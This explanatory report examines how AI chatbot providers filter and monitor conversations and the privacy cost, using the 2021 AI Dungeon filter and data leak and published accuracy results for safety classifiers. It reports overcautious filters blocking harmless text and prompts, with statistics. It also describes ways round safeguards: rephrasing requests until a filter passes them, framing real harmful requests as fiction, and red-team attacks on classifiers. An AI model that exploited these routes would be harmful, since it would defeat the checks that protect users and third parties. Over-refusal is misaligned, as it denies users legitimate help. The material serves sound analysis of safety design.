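# Filtering and monitoring public AI chatbots, and what it costs users' privacy

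## Where a provider can intervene in a private chat

A generative chatbot runs on a large language model, a system that has learned from vast amounts of writing how to continue a text. Because the model writes a new reply to whatever a person types, the conversation is open-ended, and the same window can be used for a tax question, a chapter of a thriller and an account of a divorce. The best-known such service is ChatGPT, from the American company OpenAI, which announced 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. The actual number of people may well be lower. Radar Digital reported in *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* that OpenAI's researchers have acknowledged that a count based on logins and browser cookies can include the same person more than once.

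A chatbot's provider, the company that runs it and holds the conversations, has to decide what the model may write, which messages to block, what to watch for, when an employee may read a chat and when to tell the police. These decisions apply to text that users mostly did not write for other people to read.

A companion chatbot is designed for continuing personal, emotional or romantic conversation. According to *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), the relationship might be a friendship, a mentorship, a family tie or a romance. Kindroid users can create several characters to form a support system. Once a chat passes fifty exchanges, Nika AI writes a journal entry in the companion's voice, recounting the conversation and the companion's supposed feelings about it. *Digital Companionship* (2025) lists memory among the features that enhance companionship. So a record of intimate conversation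 is often part of what users want, even before anyone considers keeping one for safety.

How a chatbot is marketed is a poor guide to how people use it. *A Life of Its Own* (2026) notes that companions and assistants increasingly run on the same software, and that general-purpose systems can come to matter emotionally to their users. In the survey behind *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), 11.8% of participants chose companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but 51.0% used words such as "friend", "companion" or "romantic partner" when they described the relationship in their own words. Providers of assistants meant for homework and spreadsheets therefore probably hold some intimate conversations too.

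Social media companies have long policed what their users write, but their methods work poorly for private chats. Posts can hurt the people who read them, and those readers can report them. A private chat has no other readers to be hurt or to report it, so the provider generally has to look for dangerous conversations itself. Removing a post also stops it from spreading, but a chat message isn't published, so removing it has no such effect. Apart from illegal material and the conversation's effect on the user, any harm happens later and outside the chat.

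A provider is partly responsible for a chat because its chatbot writes half the text, which might include dangerous instructions. The provider can also change the chatbot's answer and leave the user alone, which a social network can't do.

### One message and the places to act on it

Suppose an adult who has talked to a chatbot most evenings for a year types, "He waits by the loading dock until the manager comes out alone. His father's gun is in the bag. What does he do next?" This may be a scene from a crime story, or a plan that the writer has put in the third person out of shame or caution.

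The provider first intervened long before this chat, when it trained the model. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes training ChatGPT to refuse requests for instructions, tactics or planning that could meaningfully enable violence, while still allowing it to discuss violence for factual, historical or educational reasons, without operational detail if necessary. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, considers a harder case. He writes that by default the model should not explain how to commit suicide, but it should help an adult who is writing a story that depicts one. By that standard, the model could continue the loading dock scene, give the man second thoughts or a dropped set of keys, and leave out anything a real attacker could use.

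If the model refuses at this point, a novelist loses one paragraph, and the refusal doesn't reveal the chat to anyone. But the model has to infer the user's purpose, and anyone can claim to be writing a novel.

Providers therefore add filters, which check a single message or reply and can block or replace it at once. An input filter checks the user's message, typically with a classifier, a model that scores how likely a text is to belong to a prohibited category, here violent threats. The provider acts on any score above a set threshold. If the loading-dock message scores 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, a threshold of 0.5 means the classifier flags the message and the filter blocks it, while a threshold of 0.7 lets it through.

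If the writer is a novelist, the flag at 0.5 is a false positive, a harmless conversation that the classifier flagged. If the writer means it, the missing flag at 0.7 is a false negative, a harmful conversation that the classifier let pass. Lowering the threshold reduces false negatives but increases false positives, and raising it does the reverse. No threshold is right for both writers of this message, because the same words receive the same score. The context that could distinguish them is outside the message, such as forty pages of manuscript earlier in the chat or a complaint days earlier about the manager who fired the user. Much of what a provider does after the filter is an attempt to get that context, which causes a large part of the loss of privacy.

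An output filter checks the chatbot's reply before the user sees it. The provider can judge whether the reply would help someone ambush a person, without having to judge the writer's intentions. The filter would allow a tense paragraph about a man in a dark yard but block one about how to avoid the security cameras. Output filtering therefore interferes less with fiction, but it does little about a person who already has a gun and a plan and needs nothing from the reply.

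A provider can also steer a reply during the chat instead of blocking it, and the user may notice only a more careful answer. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes how the company does this with its chatbot, Claude. When a classifier detects a likely violation, Anthropic can automatically add instructions to the system prompt, the standing directions that the model receives along with the conversation. In a narrow set of cases, it stops the reply altogether. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) describes a different method, in which a router sends the parts of a conversation that show acute distress to a model better suited to them.

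Up to here the provider has dealt with the text. With monitoring it turns to the person. Monitoring is automated scanning of conversations that can lead to consequences for the user, such as review, a ban or a report. OpenAI's version covers behaviour as well as content, and the company's main argument for looking beyond single messages is that one message may seem harmless while a pattern, within a long chat or across several, is worrying. The loading-dock question looks different beside three earlier questions about when the warehouse closes. (A conscientious crime writer would have asked those as well.)

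A provider can also use context that builds up over time to improve the chatbot's next reply, without monitoring users or opening a case on anyone. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes safety updates that use subtle or evolving cues to help the chatbot respond safely.

When OpenAI's systems flag a conversation or an account, trained staff assess it, because software may detect a worrying signal but miss intent or nuance. They look at the message, the surrounding conversation and any relevant behaviour over time. They may dismiss the flag, escalate it for closer review or find a violation. Correcting a false positive can itself reduce privacy, because a reviewer who recognises the novelist's scene as fiction does so by reading it, and possibly some of the novelist's year of evening chats.

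If the reviewer finds a serious violation, the provider can ban the user. OpenAI may disable the account and any others the user has, and try to stop the person from opening new ones, but users can appeal. Anthropic also issues warnings, and reserves termination for severe cases. A ban hurts someone who used the chatbot as a confidant more than someone who used it for spreadsheets and can quickly switch to a competitor.

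The last step is a referral, in which the provider reports a user to the police on its own initiative. OpenAI says that most of its enforcement stays between the company and the user, but that it goes to the police if a chat suggests that someone else is in credible and imminent danger. A provider cannot undo a referral the way it can restore an account after an appeal.

### Filters and monitoring

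Microsoft's privacy documentation for the AI models it hosts for business customers, including OpenAI's, distinguishes filtering from monitoring unusually clearly. Microsoft's guardrails, formerly called "content filters", check prompts and replies in real time, and the classifiers store none of the text. A separate abuse monitoring system looks for recurring content or behaviour that suggests misuse. If it finds any, Microsoft may select a sample of the customer's prompts and replies for review, first by AI models and then, if necessary, by employees. The text for employees to review goes into a dedicated data store.

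Some customers get Microsoft's approval to turn off conversation storage and human review. Automated review may continue even then, and if it detects signs of severe or recurring abuse, Microsoft may limit the customer's access. A provider can evidently monitor conversations without storing them, as long as it can still act against the customer.

Most of a provider's later choices depend on the distinction between filtering and monitoring. A filter can block or alter a message without keeping a record or causing any further consequence, while monitoring needs at least one of these and often has both. A monitoring scan with neither would be pointless. Even Microsoft's version without stored text presumably keeps some kind of tally, since it could not detect recurring abuse without a record of earlier flags.

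A provider is technically able to log every message that its filter blocks, or to ban a user after the tenth block. Anthropic's classifiers help the company decide both when to steer a reply and when to act against an account. Whether a filter is also part of monitoring depends on what the provider does with the score, and a user who sees a blocked message cannot tell whether it was only filtered or also used for monitoring. Even if the filter keeps no record, the provider may keep the conversation for other reasons, such as the user's own chat history.

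A filter that keeps no record of earlier requests evaluates the twentieth attempt as if it were the first, so a determined person can rephrase a request until some version falls below the blocking threshold. Monitoring can detect the earlier attempts. This is probably the best general argument for monitoring, and its strength depends on the harm that the provider wants to prevent.

### Three kinds of harm and three costs to privacy

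Some conversations involve a danger to the user, such as suicide, self-harm or a mental crisis. The person at risk is reading the reply, so the reply itself can help. OpenAI has ChatGPT offer local crisis resources and encourage people to contact professionals or someone they trust. Anthropic worked with ThroughLine, an online crisis-support organisation, partly so that Claude would not simply refuse to engage. Monitoring also makes it possible to alert someone else. In April 2026 OpenAI announced a feature that would let adults name a trusted contact to be notified when the user may need support. The user at least chooses that contact. When a provider alerts someone the user did not choose, it reduces the privacy of the person it wants to protect, who may decide to confide in nobody next time.

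Harm to other people differs because the potential victim is absent. The manager at the loading dock doesn't know about the conversation and cannot take precautions. A well-judged reply may not be enough, so the case for human review and referral is strongest here, although the evidence is often at its most ambiguous. OpenAI keeps its referral criteria flexible because it recognizes that a user may never state a target, a means and a time.

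Possessing or creating some material, above all child sexual abuse material, can itself be an offence. Both companies look for known images by hash matching, which compares a digital fingerprint of an upload with a database of fingerprints from identified material. OpenAI also uses a classifier from the child-protection organisation Thorn and blocklists from the Internet Watch Foundation, and it reports attempts to upload such material. A match with a known image doesn't depend on whether the user was writing a story, so it is a much firmer basis for intervening than a score of 0.6. Newly written text has no fingerprint on file, so the provider must again rely on classifiers and judgement.

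Intervening can also affect a user's privacy in three ways. Software may scan the text, a person may read it, and a system may store it where others can reach it. A filter that keeps nothing only scans the text. An ordinary chat history is stored, but perhaps no employee will ever open it. Human review normally involves all three, because software picks out the conversation and the reviewer needs a copy to read.

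Scanning is the mildest intervention. It arguably does no harm to privacy if the score is deleted a moment later, because nobody learns anything from it. But users have to trust that the score is deleted, and they may write differently if they know a machine is checking. When an employee reads a chat, a stranger learns what the user wrote. Microsoft limits this by letting authorised employees open only text that its monitoring has flagged or that belongs to a potentially abusive pattern, and a manager has to approve the access. Such rules reduce the number of people whose chats are read, but they do less to protect those people. Recording a chat may not harm the user until years later, when a hacker, a court or the company's next owner gets the file.

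Altman compares talking to an AI with talking to a doctor or a lawyer, and wants the law to give both the same protection, with exceptions for automated monitoring of serious misuse and for human review of the gravest risks, such as threats to someone's life. The comparison works well for the recording of chats, since legal privilege largely concerns who may obtain what a professional has learned. It works less well when a reviewer reads them, because a patient chooses to tell a doctor something and sees the doctor hear it, while a chatbot user chooses to tell a machine and never addresses the reviewer.

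## AI Dungeon in 2021: a filter, then people reading private stories

In the spring of 2021, Latitude, a small company in Utah, faced most of these decisions within a few weeks and handled several of them badly. Latitude runs AI Dungeon, a text adventure game inspired by Dungeons & Dragons. The player types an action or a line of dialogue, a language model writes what happens next, and the story continues as long as the player likes. The story is private unless the player shares it.

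AI Dungeon opened in December 2019 and had over a million players within about two months, according to Utah Business. It ran on OpenAI's models, and from July 2020 it used GPT-3, OpenAI's most powerful model at the time. Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021) reported that OpenAI made most of its business customers filter profanity, hate speech and sexual content, but did not require this of Latitude, AI Dungeon's developer. Latitude offered an optional safe mode and banned players when it learned that they had generated sexual content about children, but otherwise mostly left people alone. In February 2021 its chief executive, Nick Walton, told Utah Business that the company had no intention of policing players' stories.

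In April a new monitoring system showed OpenAI that some players were typing words that led the game to generate sexual stories about children, and OpenAI asked Latitude to act immediately. But in a later apology, *OpenAI and Filters*, Latitude writes that it noticed players publishing such stories and approached OpenAI itself. OpenAI then prohibited this content, a decision Latitude supported, and told Latitude either to write its own filter in very little time or to adopt OpenAI's, which would have blocked the sex and fantasy violence common in adventure games. Latitude feared that OpenAI would cut it off, so it rushed out its own filter, which covered private stories as well as published ones.

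### The filter

Latitude switched the filter on as a test on 26 April without telling players. Some got the message "The AI doesn't know what to say" in the middle of an adult scene, and rumours of censorship spread until Latitude explained the test in a blog post the next day. Latitude said the filter targeted only sexual content involving minors, and promised to keep supporting consensual adult content, violence and profanity.

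The filter blocked far more than that. TechSpot quotes the example that became famous, "I turn on my 8-year-old laptop". The filter also flagged another player for asking after a "stupid green-jacket-wearing British boy". Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica* describes a player's story about a ballerina with a twisted ankle, which the system flagged just after the word "fuck". In the same player's story about a mother, the game blocked her from hugging her children goodbye before work.

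Latitude didn't publish its rules, but Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* (2021) calls the filter a blocklist, a list of forbidden words or phrases, and the errors fit that description. A blocklist that includes "8-year-old" will match the phrase even when it describes a laptop. A filter for sexual content involving minors has to detect both sex and a minor, and each was common on its own in this game. One player, who had found a security flaw and downloaded several hundred thousand adventures, analysed 188,000 of them and found words suggesting explicit sex in 31%. Adventure stories also often mention children, schools and small numbers. A filter that only checks whether sexual words and references to children appear in the same passage will flag a love scene between adults if one of them mentions a daughter.

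The filter also missed passages it should have flagged, and players posted screenshots of them. Adjusting a threshold does little to help a filter that makes many errors of both kinds. Latitude seems to have replaced the blocklist with a classifier at the end of July. The only detailed record of this is a page on the fan-written wiki TV Tropes, *YMMV / AI Dungeon 2*, which complains that false positives increased and that players could no longer guess what caused them.

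The model wrote some of the offending text itself. Its output became part of the story it had to continue, so a sentence the player never asked for could set off the filter on the next turn. Latitude had given the model extra training on adventure stories, and players discovered that these contained unsafe material. Latitude removed that material and trained a new model, then found that OpenAI's underlying model had learned from unsafe material too. Latitude admits that the first version of the system banned people automatically, so some players lost their accounts over text they hadn't written.

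### Staff reading private stories

In its blog post of 27 April, Latitude also said that it reviewed flagged content to improve the model, enforce its policies and comply with the law. When players asked what this meant for private stories, Latitude answered on the chat service Discord that a reviewer would stop reading if a flag looked wrong. If the flag looked right, staff "may look at the user's other stories" for further signs of prohibited use, so one flagged passage could lead them to read everything the user had written in the game.

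Such a rule can be justified, because a player's other stories may show whether a passage was an accident or a habit. But it needs a filter that is usually right, and Latitude's wasn't. Walton told Vice that staff looked at stories only in the "very few cases" that broke the terms of service. That can't have been quite right, because someone has to read a flagged passage to find out whether it breaks them. According to OpenAI's website, the game had more than 20,000 players a day. If the filter had wrongly flagged one in a hundred of them, Latitude's twenty employees would have had 200 innocent people's stories to look at every day.

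Most of the players whom reporters quoted accepted that Latitude had to act against sexual content about children, but they objected to people reading their private stories. One, who had written about a million words with the game, told Wired that the community felt betrayed. A married man had used the game to explore sexual fantasies that his wife didn't share. CabbieCat, a player who had survived child sexual abuse, used it to work through the abuse in scenes that could be paused or rewritten whenever they became too much. CabbieCat compared the announcement to learning that "there was a hidden camera in the bedroom all along".

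Players cancelled subscriptions and filled the game's forums with angry jokes. Its rating in Google's app store fell from a high of 4.8 to 2.6, but players were deliberately lowering it, so the drop is a better measure of anger than of departures. Some players prepared to leave. Within days, over 6,000 people had joined the Discord server of NovelAI, a rival that didn't yet have even a test version.

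According to Latitude's *2021 API Vulnerability*, the person who found the security flaw had access to the company's systems from 15 to 19 April and then reported it. Latitude fixed the flaw promptly but was slow to tell players, so the finder published the details. Within about a week, players learned that employees might read their stories and that a stranger could already have read them.

### The Taskup leak

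On 27 May 2021 Latitude learned that someone had posted about 100 excerpts from AI Dungeon stories on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Latitude's *Taskup Data Incident* traces them to Taskup, a firm Latitude had never hired. OpenAI investigated and told Latitude that its data-labelling vendor was using Taskup, and that a single Taskup contractor was responsible.

The contractor's job was to label text for OpenAI's effort to detect written sexual content about children. This meant reading examples and marking which were prohibited, so that a classifier could learn the difference. Some of the examples were AI Dungeon stories, which OpenAI had shared without Latitude's knowledge or permission. A player's private text had gone from Latitude to OpenAI, then to the vendor, then to Taskup, and finally to a person who put it on the internet. Latitude's promises about what its own staff would read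 did not cover anyone outside the company.

The contractor also claimed to have information that could identify one player, though that information never became public. Latitude thinks the player may have typed real names and places into an adventure. Latitude asked players for only one personal detail, an email address, but people include details from their lives in their stories, so removing the account name from a text doesn't make it anonymous.

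Latitude told its players late. It calls the delay its own mistake, but also blames its lawyers, who wanted to finish reporting to the European data-protection authorities first, and OpenAI, which had to approve all communications at the time. Latitude gave this account after it had switched to other suppliers, and it had an interest in sharing the blame. OpenAI stopped sending samples to the vendor.

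The leak exposed a privacy problem with building filters. A finished filter can check a message without storing it, but people usually have to read examples to build one. If those examples are real conversations, the users in them lose some privacy so that software can check everyone else's conversations.

### The walls approach

Latitude stopped having staff read private stories in August 2021. In the middle of that month, it also announced a stopgap agreed with OpenAI. When a player's text triggered OpenAI's filter, the game would pass the request to one of Latitude's own models instead of blocking the player. Techdirt notes that this made replies slower.

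Latitude's permanent solution was what it calls the "walls" approach. A player who runs into a wall has to take the story another way, but faces no other consequence. The approach probably dates from October 2021, when, according to TV Tropes, Latitude removed most of the old filter and stopped penalising players who triggered what was left. In an undated apology, Latitude says only that it announced the approach "last year".

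Latitude's *How does content moderation work?* explains that the model writes several possible replies each time the player types something. The filter checks them, and the player gets one that passes. If the game can't produce an acceptable reply, the player sees a message with suggestions for continuing the story. Private single-player games don't lead to flags, suspensions or bans, and no person looks at the blocked cases.

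Generating several replies reduces how often false positives interrupt players. Suppose the filter wrongly rejects one harmless reply in ten. With a single reply, it would interrupt a player about once every ten turns. With four replies and independent errors, it would reject all four only once in 10,000 turns (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). Latitude gives no such figures, and the errors can't really be independent, because all four replies continue the same story. If the filter wrongly rejects one reply in a school scene, it may well reject all four. Even so, players should see far fewer interruptions.

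Checking four candidates instead of one also weakens the filter against real violations. If the filter catches 95% of prohibited replies and a player has steered the story so that all four candidates are prohibited, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%, compared with 5% for a single reply. The player can also keep trying, since a blocked reply has no consequences.

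Latitude treats published stories differently. Its *Community Guidelines*, whose latest listed change dates from November 2025, cover everything players post publicly. An AI tool suggests an age rating, and players may not publish some content, including incest, sexual violence and the glorification of real-world tragedies. Latitude can remove a story, restrict its author's right to publish and, for the worst or most frequent offences, ban the author. Published stories, like social media posts, have readers to protect, and moderators don't invade an author's privacy by reading a story the author has chosen to share with strangers.

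The guidelines exempt private and unlisted adventures from all but one rule, which bans content "suggesting, promoting, or glorifying the sexual exploitation of children". The policy on staff reading unpublished content hasn't changed either. In 2026, Latitude's *Does the team behind AI Dungeon read my unpublished content?* answers no, unless players give permission when they ask for support, or send in their current text as feedback.

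Software still checks private play. Players choose one of three safety levels, and an outside company, Hive, scores the model's replies against that level. According to Latitude's *Managing content safety in AI Dungeon*, Hive deletes the text at once and never uses it for training. That is a much better arrangement than the one that led to Taskup, although players again depend on a supplier they didn't choose, as well as on Latitude's word. Latitude encrypts stored stories, but its systems decrypt them to show them to the player and let the model continue them. So Latitude keeps employees from reading them at least partly through a policy, which it could change.

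### What Latitude gave up

Latitude now filters private play but doesn't monitor it, so it can't notice a dangerous player. If someone wrote about abusing a real child, giving the child's name and street, the filter might block a few replies, but nobody at Latitude would know to warn the family or call the police. The stories stay on Latitude's servers, so investigators who already suspected the player could presumably ask for them. Latitude would have no flag or reviewer's assessment to hand over with them.

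Latitude also gave up a way of checking its filter, because no one can count how many blocked cases were harmless without reading them. Latitude says players now rarely have issues with the filters, but it publishes no numbers and has to rely largely on people who complain or volunteer their text.

For fiction, filtering the model's replies without monitoring users may be a good trade-off. OpenAI wanted Latitude to prevent a certain kind of text, and such a filter does that, imperfectly, without identifying who asked for it. Reading the stories would also have told Latitude little about the people who wrote them. Players of adventure games routinely kill characters, and a filter may confuse a survivor who writes about abuse in order to recover with the people it is meant to stop. Latitude's accounts of the months of monitoring mention bans, some of them wrongful, but no child protected and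 no report to the police. One player asked on Twitter at the time how the measures would "actually protect any real person", and a ban mostly sends its target to a competitor. But a few months of a hastily built system are weak evidence against a good one. The trade-off will also appeal less to anyone who believes that such stories encourage abuse, or that some of their writers are already abusers.

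The problem is worse when the harm lies outside the text. For someone who tells a companion chatbot about wanting to die, a notice that the AI can't continue may be close to the worst possible answer. But a more helpful reply doesn't require monitoring either, so this case is a stronger argument against a bare refusal than for human review. If the man at the loading dock is real, a better reply won't solve the problem.

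A provider also can't easily reserve the walls approach for fiction. If a general-purpose assistant offered a private story mode without monitoring, people planning real harm would have a good reason to present their plans as stories. AI Dungeon already has a version of this problem. Its one wall doesn't cover weapons or poisons, so if a player asks a wizard in the story for a poison recipe that works in real life, the main protection is presumably whatever the model's maker has trained it to refuse. A provider that wanted to give novelists the same privacy would need stricter filters on any reply that would be just as useful outside the story.

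## Building a filter that acts on single messages and replies

A filter that allows a story about a poisoning but blocks a working recipe for poison has to distinguish between two texts that may share most of their words. Whether it succeeds depends on which text it checks, how its makers built it and which rules they chose.

### Word lists, fingerprints and models

The simplest filter is a word list, or blocklist. It costs almost nothing to run, and the provider can always tell why it blocked a message. But because it matches spelling rather than meaning, it blocks harmless text, as when AI Dungeon blocked a mention of an 8-year-old laptop, and misses any threat that avoids the listed words.

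Hash matching for known abuse images also takes little computing power and produces few false matches, but it misses every new image. OpenAI uses it alongside classifiers that check text, images and audio in real time.

To build a classifier, a provider collects thousands of examples, has people or other models label them safe or unsafe, and adjusts a small language model until its output matches the labels. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that such a classifier never receives the written policy and infers the rules from the examples. The classifier is fast and cheap to run, but the provider has to retrain it to change a rule, such as whether to allow consensual erotica.

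Latitude's trouble with Taskup arose because the examples were real players' stories. Providers can now avoid much of this trouble by having language models write the examples. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes filters trained this way, using a "constitution" of rules about what is allowed. Real conversations are still useful for testing. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic sampled 1,000 exchanges from its chatbot's traffic to estimate what its filters would cost to run, but the calculation needed only the lengths of the texts, so nobody had to read them.

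A language model can also judge messages against a written policy. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which anyone can download, takes a policy and a text, reasons about how the policy applies to the text, and gives a verdict with its reasoning. The provider can change the rules by editing the policy. However, safety reasoning of this kind can take a lot of computing power, up to 16% of the total in some of OpenAI's launches. OpenAI also finds that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can be more accurate. For subjects such as self-harm, OpenAI therefore uses a small classifier to pick out relevant content and a reasoning model to judge it.

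The written reasoning can help a provider understand why a text failed, but it isn't a dependable record. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) warns that the reasoning can include rules that aren't in the policy.

The model-based filter that takes the least computation is a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the chatbot already computes as it reads and writes. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a probe on one mid-sized model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or part of a word), against roughly 8 billion for a small separate classifier. But a probe needs access to the inside of the model, and an app that rents its model from another company doesn't have that access, as Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026) note in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip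 Processor for the Next Token*. This presumably rules out probes for many small companion apps.

### From a text to a score

Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026), in *HaloGuard 2.0*, describe in unusual detail how a classifier reaches a decision. Their filter, from the start-up Astroware AI, checks a reply while the chatbot is still writing it. After each token, a small language model represents the user's message and the reply so far as a list of 1,024 numbers. A final layer multiplies these by weights learned in training and adds them up, once for "unsafe" (*u*) and once for "safe" (*s*). A standard formula then turns the two totals into a score between 0 and 1:

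score = eᵘ / (eᵘ + eˢ)

If *u* is 1.2 and *s* is 0.8, the score is about 0.60.

HaloGuard stops the reply if one token scores at least 0.975, or if two in a row score at least 0.70. Suppose the scores run 0.10, 0.74, 0.31, 0.72, 0.81. The lone 0.74 has no effect, but the filter stops the reply at 0.81 because the previous score was also above 0.70. A single threshold of 0.70 would have stopped the reply at its second token, perhaps over one alarming word in a harmless sentence. The check takes 0.37 milliseconds per token on a data-centre chip that checks 64 replies at once.

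A classifier's score depends heavily on its training examples, so a score of 0.60 doesn't mean there is a 60% chance the user is dangerous. When Alibaba's Qwen team doubled the proportion of safe examples, its classifier began to pass borderline texts it had previously flagged (*Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, 2025). So a provider can't take a threshold from one classifier and use it with another. The filter in *PGuard* (2026) even has separate thresholds for users' messages and for replies.

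Training can also teach a classifier to rely on the wrong cues. HaloGuard sometimes flagged "crack" in a passage about pastry, "coke" when it meant the drink, and "kill the lights". More seriously, its first version mostly judged the user's prompt and ignored the reply. Lenin and colleagues tested this with 332 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair answered the same prompt, but one stayed safe and the other turned harmful partway through. The filter flagged only the harmful reply in 13.9% of pairs, both replies in 45.8%, and neither in 40.4%. It never flagged only the safe reply, though a filter that was judging the replies would probably have made that mistake occasionally.

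Nearly all the harmful replies in the training data were harmful from the first word, so the classifier could do well using the prompt alone. In use, such a filter marks down even good replies to alarming questions. If someone asks what happens after an overdose, it may block a reply telling them to go to hospital.

The team generated 106,043 new replies, pairing every safe reply with a harmful one to the same prompt, and retrained a copy of the filter on them. The released version, an average of the old and retrained models, produced 38% fewer false positives. In an earlier attempt, the team had relabelled 19,033 borderline replies as safe without adding harmful counterparts. This halved the false positive rate, but the filter started to treat whole topics as safe, and its recall, the share of harmful replies it catches, fell by 17 percentage points.

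### Checking the message, the reply or both

An input filter blocks a prompt before the chatbot writes anything, so no harmful text reaches the user. But it has to predict how the chatbot would have answered. The Qwen team found that harmfulness labels vary more between public test sets for prompts than for replies. The team suspects this is because some test-makers let borderline prompts through and trust the chatbot to answer well, while others prefer to block them. If someone uses a chatbot as a diary, blocking a borderline prompt means rejecting a diary entry.

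A filter that waits for the finished reply has the most text to judge, but the user must either wait too or read the reply before it has been checked. Most chatbots display their replies word by word, so checking a reply as the chatbot writes it is often more practical, though slightly less accurate. Qwen3Guard's version for unfinished replies scores about two points lower on average than its version for finished ones. In 813 harmful replies where people had marked the first harmful sentence, the version for unfinished replies flagged the reply in exactly that sentence about 86% of the time.

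*SentGuard* (2026) describes a compromise, a filter that checks the reply after each sentence. It caught 90.5% of harmful replies within two sentences and wrongly stopped 7.41% of safe ones. *FreoStream* (2026) reports that filters working on unfinished text often block sensitive but harmless content. Such filters also let the user read whatever came before the flag, unless the provider slightly delays the display, as Lenin and colleagues recommend for the most severe harms. The delay would also keep a distressed user from seeing a reply break off mid-sentence.

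Some replies can only be judged alongside the message that prompted them, so an exchange classifier reads both. "Sure, here is the recipe", for example, is fine after a question about soup. When Anthropic tested an exchange classifier against its older, separate input and output filters, hired testers found fewer than half as many serious weaknesses per attempt. The counts were small, with 2 for the exchange classifier and 13 for the separate filters, and the exchange classifier cost 50% more to run. It is still probably the better design for personal chats, because a short answer such as "I think you should do it" can't be judged without the question.

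### Fiction, confidences and role-play

A single exchange often doesn't give a filter enough context to judge it correctly. "I can't do this any more" may be about a spreadsheet or about suicide, and the previous ten minutes of conversation usually show which. "If you leave, I'll find you" could be a message to a real former partner or a line in a vampire romance. A woman who tells her companion chatbot how an uncle abused her when she was nine will use many of the words that a filter for abuse material is built to detect.

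Filters differ in how much of this context they get. HaloGuard 2.0 takes one message and one reply, and its makers trained it on texts of up to 2,048 tokens, perhaps 1,500 English words. They leave scoring whole conversations to future work. The novelist's forty pages of manuscript would make no difference to such a filter. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard can judge a full chat, but it then has to process much more text.

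Context can't excuse everything, either. A companion character who begs a lonely user to join her in death is playing a role, but may also be encouraging a suicide. Lenin and colleagues distinguish harmful from harmless replies largely by how usable the details are, so a historian can read about chemical attacks in the First World War but can't get instructions for one. This test works well for the loading-dock scene but badly for emotional harm, which a reply can cause without any technical detail.

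Sometimes a filter blocks fiction because its rules require it to. Qwen3Guard's violence category covers depictions of violence as well as instructions for it, and its sexual category includes any sexual description of a person. A filter that applied these rules perfectly would flag most thrillers and nearly all erotic role-play. These flags would be correct under the filter's policy, even if a novelist considered them false positives.

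Qwen3Guard labels text as safe, controversial or unsafe, and lets providers choose whether to treat controversial text as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). To find controversial cases, the Qwen team trained models on different mixes of safe and unsafe examples and looked for texts on which the models disagreed.

The choice of mode greatly affects F1, a score out of 100 that combines recall with precision, the share of flagged texts that are harmful. On Aegis, a test set with strict labels, the mid-sized Qwen3Guard scores 90.8 in strict mode and 76.3 in loose mode. On ToxicChat, whose labels are more permissive, it scores 69.5 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. A provider that picks a filter by its published score is therefore also adopting someone's judgment of what counts as harmful.

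A companion chatbot service could write its own policy for a model like gpt-oss-safeguard to apply. The policy might allow one fictional character to threaten another, forbid usable instructions for causing harm, and treat users' first-person accounts of abuse as told in confidence. OpenAI's published tests don't show how well the model would apply such rules.

Context can also come from outside the conversation. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that the safety checks on its most powerful public models cover everything the model reads, including memory, files and search results, so text the user never typed can cause a block. If a companion chatbot worked this way, one stored memory of abuse could presumably trigger the filter repeatedly. For two other models, Anthropic says it is also factoring in "account trust signals". A filter that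 uses these signals depends on information about the user as well as the message, which brings it closer to monitoring.

### How accurate current filters are

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers have the best published results, but they cover a narrow range of subjects, mainly chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In Anthropic's tests, the first version cut the success rate of attempts to get prohibited answers from 86% to 4.4%. It also refused an extra 0.38% of harmless requests and added 23.7% to computing costs. No filter stops every attempt, and people keep looking for ways around them.

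In the version Cunningham and colleagues describe, a probe checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a separate classifier. The system combines the two scores, giving the probe's slightly more weight. It can tolerate many false positives from the probe because a flag leads only to another automated check. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe passed on about 5.5% of exchanges, and the whole system flagged 0.05%, or about one in every 100 that the probe had passed on.

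The added computation fell to about 1%. Anthropic also reports an 87% fall in refusals of harmless requests, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but that probably overstates the improvement. The 0.05% is the share of all requests that the system flagged, harmless or not. The previous generation's rate on real traffic was 0.073%, according to the paper's table, which makes the fall about a third.

Testers spent over 1,700 hours on about 198,000 attempts to defeat Cunningham and colleagues' finished system and found one serious weakness. The paper doesn't give a simple detection rate for that system. On about 7,000 older attempts to obtain weapons information, roughly 1.4% succeeded against a probe used alone, with its threshold set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations.

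gpt-oss-safeguard scored lower, but its task was broader. OpenAI gave it several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if every label was right. The larger version was correct on 46.3% of texts, the smaller one on 43.6%, and OpenAI's internal equivalent on 52.2%. It would do better with a single policy. On ToxicChat, the two versions had F1 scores of 79.3 and 79.9.

Manohararajah and Thangarasa ran several downloadable filters on the same test items. They also measured how often each filter flagged harmless prompts designed to sound harmful, using PHTest and the thousand hardest prompts in OR-Bench. Their own company makes the Polyglot filter in the last row, so its good results deserve some caution.

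| Filter | F1, English prompts | F1, English replies | Harmless prompts flagged, PHTest | Harmless prompts flagged, OR-Bench (hardest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 (Meta) | 75.8 | 68.1 | 6.8% | 10.6% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b (OpenAI) | 86.3 | 80.8 | 17.8% | 90.5% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B (Alibaba) | 89.9 | 83.7 | 23.8% | 82.2% |
| Polyglot-DC2-Guard | 88.9 | 83.5 | 9.8% | 7.2% |

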